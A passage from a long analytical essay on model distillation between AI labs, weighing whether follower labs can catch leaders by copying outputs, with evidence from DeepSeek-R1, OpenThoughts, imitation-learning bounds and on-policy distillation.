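Copying itself accounts only for this minimum lag. A developer that adds nothing to what it copies stays behind however many chips it owns (a later section covers students that surpass their teachers). The rest of the argument that followers never overtake depends on computing power. A follower that copied the leader's outputs and had as many chips would be a few months behind with an equal budget for research, and Epoch AI gives no reason why it would stay behind.

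Epoch AI acknowledges that copying would even help such a follower get ahead. If the leader gains 14 points a year, a follower four months behind needs inventions of its own worth about 4.7 points to catch up, while one ten months behind needs 11.7. Each month that copying takes off the lag reduces the amount needed by more than a point.

How long the computing gap will last is therefore a central question. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are spending heavily on data centres while export controls limit what Chinese labs can buy. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. In the longer term, China could make more of its own chips.

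China also gets some chips by other means. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists trade data from 2024 and 2025 consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. That is far more than the $357 million a year that MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research computing, though the data don't show who received the chips.

A large algorithmic advance could also let a follower overtake the leader. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of the computing used to train OpenAI's o1, about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations against a speculative $4 \times 10^{25}$, and it came close to OpenAI's level on some benchmarks. This suggests that a ten-fold gap in training computing isn't always decisive. But DeepSeek reached that level after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models work, so R1 is an example of catching up with less computing.

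To overtake the leader, a follower would have to make an advance of its own and keep it to itself for long enough. Since September 2024, reasoning models have pushed the frontier up by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. If only the follower had an advance of that size, it would gain about 8 points a year on the leader and need seven months to close a 4.7-point gap. Several labs had their own reasoning models less than seven months after o1. A developer that publishes its methods and releases its weights, as DeepSeek does, would probably have even less time before rivals matched its advance.

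Some observers doubt that followers must stay behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post written after the release of Kimi K3, says the American lead is less clear than it was. It also says a model can catch up in coding while remaining worse in other areas, so a follower could overtake in one field long before it overtakes overall.

AI systems that do AI research could instead help the leader pull further ahead. A leader with more chips can run more copies of its best model to speed up its own work. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling about once a month. In April 2026, Epoch AI called the gains from using AI in research noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The lead in ability could then grow even if the gap in computing stayed at ten-fold.

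## The view that copying matters little beside the follower's own training

A third group thinks both of these views overstate the importance of copying. Its members agree that developers train on rivals' text and that this helps, but they see the text mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning. They think most of the improvement comes from the model's own attempts during that later training, which a rival can't supply. If they are right, a follower that lost access to the leader's outputs would need some extra time and money, but the lead wouldn't grow much.

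### From copied text to reinforcement learning

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects has made this case several times. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (2026) explains that copied text matters most in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and mid-training, where it gives a model its first reasoning habits. A typical dataset has about a million prompts with good answers, and finding the prompts is often the hardest part. The developer then generates more data, filters it and runs a lot of reinforcement learning.

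A rival's text can't replace that last stage, since the attempts have to be the model's own. Generating them takes most of the computing, according to Interconnects. They also have to be recent. The recipe in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) discards any attempt from a version of the model more than 40 training updates old. If a model's own attempts become outdated that quickly, attempts from another company's model would be even less suitable.

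A rival's model could still grade the attempts. Ben Thompson argues that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning too, and that it is becoming more important. Lambert replies that such grading is messy and gives only a modest benefit, and that a model like Anthropic's Fable costs too much to use that way. But the cost objection applies only to the most expensive models, and cheaper ones can grade too.

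### Why reinforcement learning needs a foothold

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already gets right some of the time. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the results. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds once, earning a reward of 1. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

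With a probability $p$ of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 is $1-(1-p)^{16}$:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

In this illustration, if copied traces raised the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the model would have something to learn from on about fifty times as many problems. This is why copying a fairly small amount of text can be so useful.

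In *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025), engineers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, report that a model trained by reinforcement learning from the start often failed to follow their multi-step instructions. Before reinforcement learning, they therefore trained the model on reasoning traces from more advanced models, keeping only the traces that reached the known correct answer.

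### Getting a foothold without a teacher

A model can get its first successes in other ways. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their model could not solve at first. Denser rewards, incentives for variety and better ways of assigning credit did not help. After they added easier problems to the training set, the model eventually solved the hard ones.

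*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a different solution for programming problems. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its programs passed. Fewer than 1% of its programs then passed every test, but that was enough for the researchers to switch to rewarding only programs that did. The model then learned to solve almost the whole family of problems. The two studies disagree about whether partial credit is enough, and the answer may depend on the task.

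A developer can also sample many answers from its own model, train on the correct ones and repeat. This takes more computing than copying, but it doesn't require another model as a teacher.

People who hold this view add that the first success is seldom the main obstacle. Developers also need varied tasks, which a teacher model can help write, as well as checkers that the model can't trick and software that keeps long training runs stable. Some of Microsoft's early runs collapsed because of small numerical differences between the software that generated attempts and the software that trained the model on them, a problem that copied answers wouldn't have fixed.

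### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known evidence that a model can learn to reason without copied traces is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model, V3-Base. Guo, Yang and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that they gave it no examples of reasoning. The prompt only told the model to reason before answering, and fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the right format. According to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

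The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over its answers. (An earlier version of the preprint gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%.) The model's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

R1-Zero's reasoning, however, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly outside the kinds of problem it had trained on. DeepSeek therefore trained the final R1 on thousands of example traces before reinforcement learning. The middle column below shows Dev1, an early version of R1 that had those examples but not the later training.

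| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 Dev1 | Final R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 53.3 |

The examples made the model better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, a decline Guo and colleagues attribute to the small dataset. Later training recovered the loss. The final R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics and was worse at graduate-level science, so the extra stages improved its usefulness more than its reasoning. R1-Zero also helped seed the full model, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*.

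The evidence is weaker for small models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that small models trained on R1's traces did better than small models trained with the same reinforcement learning as R1. Lambert is also unsure whether DeepSeek's approach is useful for models the size of Olmo 3. A follower probably needs a large base model to do without a teacher.

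Microsoft AI took the same route in 2026 with MAI-Thinking-1. It pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, tried to remove all AI-written text, and began reinforcement learning without showing the model any reasoning traces. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, and Microsoft calls it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model. Microsoft concedes that distillation is faster, but argues that abilities learned through it hold up less well during long reinforcement learning. Microsoft had 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for pre-training, more than many followers have.

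Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training DeepSeek's R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Copying could have saved at most a small part of that total. However, the figures probably leave out many of the experiments, and reinforcement learning runs have grown since.

### Paying experts instead

Western developers need example solutions too, and they buy many of them. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay engineers, scientists and other professionals to solve problems and explain their reasoning, then sell the results to AI labs. Chinese developers could hire Chinese experts to do the same. On this argument, Chinese labs learn from Western models because that is cheaper than paying experts, so a ban on copying would make example solutions more expensive for them but not unobtainable.

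Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and found that China has no comparable data industry. One team told him it had tried Chinese vendors, but their data was poor. Xu thinks the problem is solvable because supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter. DeepSeek already licenses some data from outside providers, according to a company statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

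Xu also thinks the need for copied data varies between labs. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are short of data, while those inside Alibaba, ByteDance or Xiaomi can get it from their parent companies' other businesses. He expects losing copied data to be a temporary setback, mainly for the independent labs.

Copying also saves computing power. Interconnects describes it as a shortcut to more computing for any developer, because an API charges by use, while a large cluster requires a big commitment in advance. The Olmo 3 team generated synthetic data using millions of chip-hours on donated or subsidised machines, and could not have afforded to buy the equivalent chips.

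But human solutions can't fully replace a model's traces, because experts often leave out steps that seem obvious to them. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that, for very hard problems, developers have to expand experts' solutions into fuller reasoning before a model can learn from them. DeepSeek also found that human answers often omit reflection and checking. Lambert says that openly documented recipes no longer use much human demonstration data for SFT, so experts may now be more useful for creating tasks and judging answers.

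Switching to experts would also take time, and Xu doesn't estimate how long the setback would last. A six-month setback would more than double the recent four-month lag of the best open-weight models.

Xu also argues, as reported in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, that leaders might benefit from letting some copying continue. Labs that depend on copying may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, whereas cutting them off would force them to learn. This argument holds only if copying keeps those labs from learning. Lambert thinks Chinese labs already have excellent reinforcement learning systems, which suggests that they have learned much of what they need.

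### Is copying becoming less important?

Lambert argues that distillation's share of a model's final performance is falling. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced much more of the improvement over the base model. Since R1, reinforcement learning has been central, and SFT has mainly prepared models for it. He expects the trend to continue, partly because open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers and are sometimes better at it than the strongest closed models.

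Recent training methods support this view. DeepSeek and Nvidia merge their specialist models through on-policy distillation, which can't use a rival's closed model.

The amount of teacher-written text has nevertheless grown enormously. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, from Lambert's own course, gives approximate sizes for well-known SFT datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million |
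| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million | 500 million |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion |

The number of prompts rose about 23-fold and the number of tokens a thousand-fold, so the average example became much longer, as expected when datasets include reasoning traces. Copied text could therefore provide a smaller share of the final improvement even though developers use far more of it.

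Copying's share is also a poor measure of its importance if later gains depend on it. Reinforcement learning on a problem achieves nothing if the model never solves it, so a few copied traces may make the rest of the training possible. A more useful measure would be how much longer the same developer would take to reach the same level without a teacher. Lambert infers the decline from how recipes have changed, which doesn't measure that extra time.

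### Why labs still take the risk

Labs have gone to a lot of trouble and risk to get this text, which would be odd if copying it made little difference. Anthropic says three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. The political risk is also growing. By May 2026, according to Interconnects, American politicians had responded with a bill, an executive order and scrutiny of US companies that build on Chinese models.

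This shows that the labs value the data, but they may not need it. A moderate saving could justify the risk if they didn't expect much punishment, and until recently they had little reason to expect it. According to Interconnects, developers have rarely enforced terms that forbid training competing models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

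### New domains

Lambert concedes that copied text is probably very useful when a model moves into a new domain. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect some problems, get a frontier model to answer them and use the results for a first round of supervised fine-tuning. The follower would still have to do most of the later training itself.

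*Wan-R1* (2026) shows how much some initial ability can matter in an unfamiliar domain. The researchers wanted a video-generating model to solve mazes, but the base model almost never succeeded. Reinforcement learning alone gave poor results, so they first used SFT on examples of solved mazes. A simple program can produce those examples, but no simple program can do the same for research physics.

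This concession matters because a lead consists partly of abilities that followers don't yet have. The leader has to get its first successes with these abilities from experts or by trial and error, but a follower with the leader's answers can skip some of that work. Copying might therefore add little to a model's overall performance and still reduce how long the leader stays ahead in its newest abilities.

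### What "without a teacher" means

R1-Zero may have had some help from other models. *DeepSeek-R1* says that V3-Base's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the data included a lot of reasoning about mathematics and code. This helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to improve.

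Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, says DeepSeek needed a base model that already guessed fairly well. If the right answer was among the model's 15 most likely guesses, reinforcement learning could make it the most likely one. Some of that initial ability may have come from AI-written text.

DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that the model didn't learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure of this, but that other labs' replications suggest DeepSeek's method is good enough without those examples.

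Microsoft tried harder to exclude AI-written text. It filtered its data and left out dataset-sharing sites such as Hugging Face. But the web pages it collected ran up to September 2025, months after R1 had made long reasoning traces freely available, and its filters probably missed some AI-written text. Microsoft also used language models to choose which passages to keep from some sources, though it didn't let them add any text.

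R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 are therefore good evidence that a developer doesn't need to collect a rival's reasoning traces, but weaker evidence that a model can learn to reason without any help from other models. A follower that lost access to the leader's API would still get some of that help from the open web.

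## How much ability passes through a model's outputs

All three views depend on how much a student model can learn from a teacher model's text. The first careful tests, in 2023, found that students picked up a teacher's style and little else. Since 2025, researchers who trained students on reasoning traces have found much larger gains, especially in mathematics. Skill at long tasks is harder to copy, because the student's mistakes build up.

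### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several teams trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The main dataset held about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT and some 37,000 other answers. People had already posted all of it online, so collecting it required no access to OpenAI's API.

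About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of exam knowledge, programming and facts from Wikipedia, the students did no better than the base models they started from. Training on more of ChatGPT's output didn't help, and some scores fell.

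The crowd workers had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it used a list 83% of the time. The students also sounded as confident as ChatGPT, and raters without expert knowledge often missed their factual errors.

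Gudibande and colleagues got better results with a narrow dataset. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, the Wikipedia test, and trained student models only on these. ChatGPT scored 31 on that test.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

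The narrow data closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one, while the broad data widened the gap.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argues that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that a little fine-tuning only teaches it how to use that knowledge. Training it to give answers it has no basis for may even teach it to guess. Moving to a larger base model raised scores far more than adding ChatGPT data did, so the paper concludes that the base model sets the limit. It suggests that a follower would need a dataset approaching the size of a pre-training corpus to match ChatGPT broadly.

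The students did pick up ChatGPT's caution. They produced less toxic text the longer they trained, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Whether distilled models lose their teacher's safeguards, as Anthropic warns, therefore depends on what the follower collects. A broad sample of the teacher's answers will include some refusals for the student to learn from, unless someone filters them out.

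### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small models that it had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It used only SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for the four students based on Qwen models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
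| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics but far below it on science and programming. It had learned a way of working through mathematics problems without becoming stronger overall.

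The quality of the base model still mattered, as well as its size, which fits the conclusion from 2023. A 70-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek built on Llama scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student, which had less than half as many parameters. The Llama student did a little better than the Qwen student in science, at 65.2%.

Reasoning traces don't explain all of the improvement since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took 4 billion tokens, about 27 times as much text as the largest of the ChatGPT experiments used. The base models were also better, and the tests covered the kinds of problem R1 was best at. Training on a narrow range of tasks had already worked fairly well in 2023.

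DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning. It trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size, and trailed it by 7 points in science and 17 in programming.

Smaller models gained even less from reinforcement learning. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve, to 22.3%. The distilled model of that size scored 55.5%, though it had a different starting point.

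For a follower with a small model, copying is clearly the better choice if it has to pick between copying and reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which a follower doesn't pay. It is less relevant to a follower with a large model, since R1-Zero reached 77.9% without any example traces. A follower can also use both methods. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its distilled models to show what distillation could do alone, and noted that adding it could raise their scores substantially.

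### The best teacher is often not the strongest model

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that the most capable model a follower can reach is not always the best one to copy. They ran more than a thousand experiments to find out what makes a good set of reasoning traces. In most of them, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples, changed one thing at a time, and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks.

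To compare teachers, they had three models answer the same questions:

| Teacher | Student's average, programming questions | Student's average, mathematics questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 is the stronger model. R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a test based on Indian engineering entrance exams. QwQ-32B's students outscored R1's by a small margin overall, though well outside the measurement error, and by nearly 7 points on the mathematics benchmarks. The students that learned programming from Phi-4 solved almost no programming problems, which looks more like a problem with the form of their answers than with Phi-4's ability.

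The Olmo 3 team's setback with traces from Qwen 3 32B may be a similar case. But the model had already learned from a large set of traces by then, so the setback may have another cause.

Guha and colleagues then built OpenThoughts 3, with 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it. They report that the model beats DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by 15 points on AIME 2025 and by 20.5 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond figure is probably too high, because they measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, whereas DeepSeek reports 49.1%. Using DeepSeek's score would reduce the advantage to under 5 points.

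One possible reason for QwQ's success is that teacher and student both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ's traces may have been easier for the student to continue. Work on on-policy distillation offers some support. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) cites findings that a teacher's abilities can transfer poorly when the two models were fine-tuned very differently, even if both started from the same base model. A short round of SFT before distillation can bring the student closer to its teachers. If similarity between teacher and student matters this much, a rival's best closed model may be a worse teacher than its scores suggest, because it shares little training history with the follower's own model.

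Developers have moved the same way in their in-house work. The specialist teachers in the recipes Hugging Face reviewed usually come from the same base model as the student. The developer of GLM-5 used an earlier version of the model as the teacher, to recover abilities lost in later training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, went further with Composer 2.5 by putting a hint about the desired behaviour into the model's prompt, then training the model to behave the same way without the hint.

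*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a student model that learned from several such specialists and matched or beat the best of them in most fields. Given these results, a follower has less need for a rival's model, but only for abilities that its own models can already reach by reinforcement learning.

### How mistakes build up over a long task

All the benchmarks above require a single answer, and copying is harder when a task takes many steps. Suppose a follower trains a coding agent on transcripts in which the leader's agent opens the right file, fixes the bug and runs the tests. Suppose the follower's agent then opens the wrong file and edits it. If the leader's agent never made that mistake, no transcript shows how to notice the bad edit and undo it, so the next step is likely to be wrong too.

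Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose that a task has $H$ steps and pays a total reward of at most $R$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance per step that the student acts differently from the teacher, measured in situations the teacher reaches. If $J$ is the expected total reward, then

$$J_{\text{teacher}} - J_{\text{student}} \lesssim R\,H\,\varepsilon$$

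where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". When every step can earn one point, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

The square appears because longer tasks give the student more chances to go wrong and leave more steps to lose afterwards. By step $t$, the chance that the student has made a mistake is about $t\varepsilon$. If it never recovers, it loses every step from then on, and adding up $t\varepsilon$ over all the steps gives about $\varepsilon H^2/2$. The table shows the expected loss for a student that makes a mistake at one step in a thousand:

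| Steps in the task | Steps lost if it recovers at once | Steps lost if it never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Lengthening the task from 10 steps to 100 raises the loss in the last column about ninety-fold. The growth slows after that only because a student can't lose more steps than the task has. If the task is scored only at the end and one mistake ruins it, the student fails 10% of the time at 100 steps and 63% of the time at 1,000.

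Reasoning traces probably lessen this. R1 often checks its work and backtracks, so its traces include mistakes followed by recoveries. A student can learn to check and backtrack from these traces, although its own mistakes may differ from the teacher's.

### Can a good enough copy avoid the problem?

For years researchers took the quadratic growth as a reason to avoid training on an expert's transcripts alone, which they call behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that the problem is smaller than it seemed. The older analysis counts wrong actions one step at a time, but SFT usually minimises a logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability the student assigns to the whole transcript. A low loss therefore limits the chance that the student goes wrong anywhere in the transcript, however long it is.

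For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that

$$J_{\text{teacher}} - J_{\text{student}} \lesssim \frac{R \,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of transcripts and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different behaviours the student's design allows it to learn. The length of the task now matters only through $R$. If each step earns a point, the loss grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, but it can greatly overstate the loss for this kind of training.

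The proof assumes that the student can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly and that the teacher doesn't choose at random. Language models, however, choose their words partly at random. Foster and colleagues show that for such teachers, the number of transcripts needed can again grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if the student can query the teacher interactively.

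They also ran experiments in which the student always had the same design as its teacher. With a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students did about as well on long runs as on short ones. The exception was a small language task in which the model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences needed a more complex network to represent the teacher, and the students did worse on them.

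A small student copying a large teacher breaks the first condition. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of a student that cannot represent its teacher, and show that errors can then grow with the length of the answer. They measure the distance between two models' outputs by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions. If the best possible small student would be 0.0001 away from the teacher, next-token training can, in the worst case, produce a student about 0.1 away on a 1,000-token answer, or about 1,000 times as far. They prove that no method based on scoring one token at a time can avoid this in general, even if the student trains on its own attempts.

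These are worst-case results, and real models may do much better. But the results suggest that accumulated errors are a much smaller problem for a follower whose base model is nearly as capable as the leader's than for one training a small, cheap model. The follower with the best chance of catching up is therefore also the one that can copy long tasks most reliably.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

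Another remedy is to let the student act and have the teacher respond to what it does. Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods of this kind. In DAgger, a well-known successor, the student attempts the task, the teacher shows what it would have done at each point the student reached, and the student trains on those corrections. Foster and colleagues give the loss as

$$J_{\text{teacher}} - J_{\text{student}} \lesssim \frac{\mu\, H \,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

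where $\mu$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can always recover quickly, $\mu$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length.

On-policy distillation applies this idea to every token. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* treats it as reinforcement learning in which each token gets its own score. In its simplest form, the score is $\ln(P/Q)$, where $P$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $Q$ is the student's.

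In the earlier example, "The capital of Australia is", the student gave "Melbourne" a probability of 0.45 and the teacher gave it 0.02. If the student writes "Melbourne", the score is ln(0.02/0.45), or about −3.1, so the student becomes much less likely to write it again. "Canberra" would have scored about +0.6.

This is why the standard method needs the teacher's probabilities. The teacher didn't write "Melbourne", so the number 0.02 appears nowhere in its text. Some developers use even more information. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one student is trained with two specialist teachers, and the loss compares the student's and teachers' probabilities for every word in the vocabulary at each position.

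Besides DeepSeek and Nvidia, *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) lists Xiaomi and Moonshot's Kimi team among the developers that merge their specialists this way. The method may not always be worth the effort. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation worked just as well, and averaging the specialists' parameters captured most of the gain. If these results hold more widely, a rival that has only text is at less of a disadvantage than the efficiency figures for on-policy training suggest.

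### Doing without the probabilities

A follower could estimate the teacher's probabilities for the next token by requesting that token a hundred times and counting how often each answer appears. Doing this for every token of a 10,000-token answer would take a million requests, so nobody is likely to do it.

"Black-box" methods are attempts at a substitute for which the follower needs only text from the teacher. In adversarial training, a second model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student earns a reward when that model mistakes its answer for the teacher's. The student therefore learns from its own attempts. But it may earn the reward by sounding like the teacher without being right, which the 2023 experiments showed is easy to do.

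The follower can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts. Foster and colleagues construct a case where a student can learn a task from grades on very few attempts, but would need an enormous number of the teacher's transcripts to learn it by copying. Adding grades to those transcripts would not help, because the student needs grades on its own attempts. The case is artificial, but it gives a reason to expect that a grader can teach things that example answers can't.

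DAgger itself doesn't need probabilities either, only the teacher's choice of action. That could make it practical for agents, where an action may be a whole command or file edit rather than a single token. A follower could run its own agent, send the leader's model the record so far after each step, and train on what that model would do next. A 50-step task would need 50 requests. Compounding errors therefore protect the leader less than they first appear to, at least while the follower can keep querying the leader's model.

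A follower can also combine the approaches by training a specialist on a rival's text, improving it by reinforcement learning, and then using it as a teacher for its main model. Since the follower owns the specialist, it can read all of the specialist's probabilities, so only the first step would have to rely on text.

### What transfers, and how much data it takes

DeepSeek's distilled models give a rough ranking of which abilities pass best through a model's outputs. The table shows each student's score as a share of R1's. GPQA Diamond has four choices per question, so a model that guesses gets 25% on average. The last column subtracts that 25% from both scores before calculating the share.

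| Student | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 billion parameters | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| 14 billion | 87% | 81% | 73% |
| 7 billion | 70% | 57% | 52% |
| 1.5 billion | 36% | 26% | 19% |

At every size, mathematics transferred best and science worst, probably because competition mathematics depends mostly on method, while graduate-level science also requires a lot of knowledge, which small models have less room to store. These shares overstate what the students learned from R1, since their base models could already solve some of the problems.

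Knowledge has been hard to copy in other experiments too. Guha and colleagues compared several small reasoning models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. None scored above 13%, though some did very well in mathematics. But followers may not need to copy much knowledge, because they can get it from the same books and web pages as the leader.

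The amount of data needed is modest for mathematics and programming. Guha and colleagues trace their progress through four datasets, each used to train a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Examples in the dataset | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 |

More data helped, but the last step raised the AIME score by nearly 15 points with only a fifth more examples, so most of that gain must have come from better questions and the change of teacher. Two good sources of programming questions worked better than sixteen sources of mixed quality.

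A follower also needs far fewer questions than training examples. Guha and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of about 75,000 questions, which gave them 1.2 million examples. Removing wrong answers made no significant difference, which suggests that a student model learns from how the teacher model works through a problem even when the result is wrong. It also means the follower doesn't have to check the answers.

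Such a dataset would be cheap. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1 would cost $40,000, and the roughly 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 would cost $100,000. These figures assume that the teacher model shows its reasoning, as R1 and QwQ do, but leading developers can hide their models' reasoning.

Nobody has published a comparable measurement for long agent tasks, such as a day's work on a large program. Transcripts of these tasks are longer, so they cost more to collect, and a student model can make more kinds of mistakes that the transcripts don't cover. A follower would probably need far more data for these tasks than for mathematics, as well as a base model close to the leader's.

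## Whether a student model can pass its teacher

A student model that reproduces its teacher's answers perfectly is only as good as its teacher, so a follower can't overtake the leader by copying alone. But developers also choose which answers to keep, use several teachers and train the student further, and each of these can make the student better than the model it learned from.

### The ceiling argument

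Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of the ceiling argument for any number of teachers. Suppose that each training question goes to one of $k$ teachers at random and that the student has unlimited data. Ordinary training then makes the student answer like a random mixture of its teachers. If $R(f_i)$ is the average score of teacher $i$, the student's score is

$$R_{\text{student}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

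The student's score is an average of its teachers' scores, so it can't be higher than the best teacher's. With a single teacher, the two scores are equal, so if the teacher gets 70% of questions right, the student does too.

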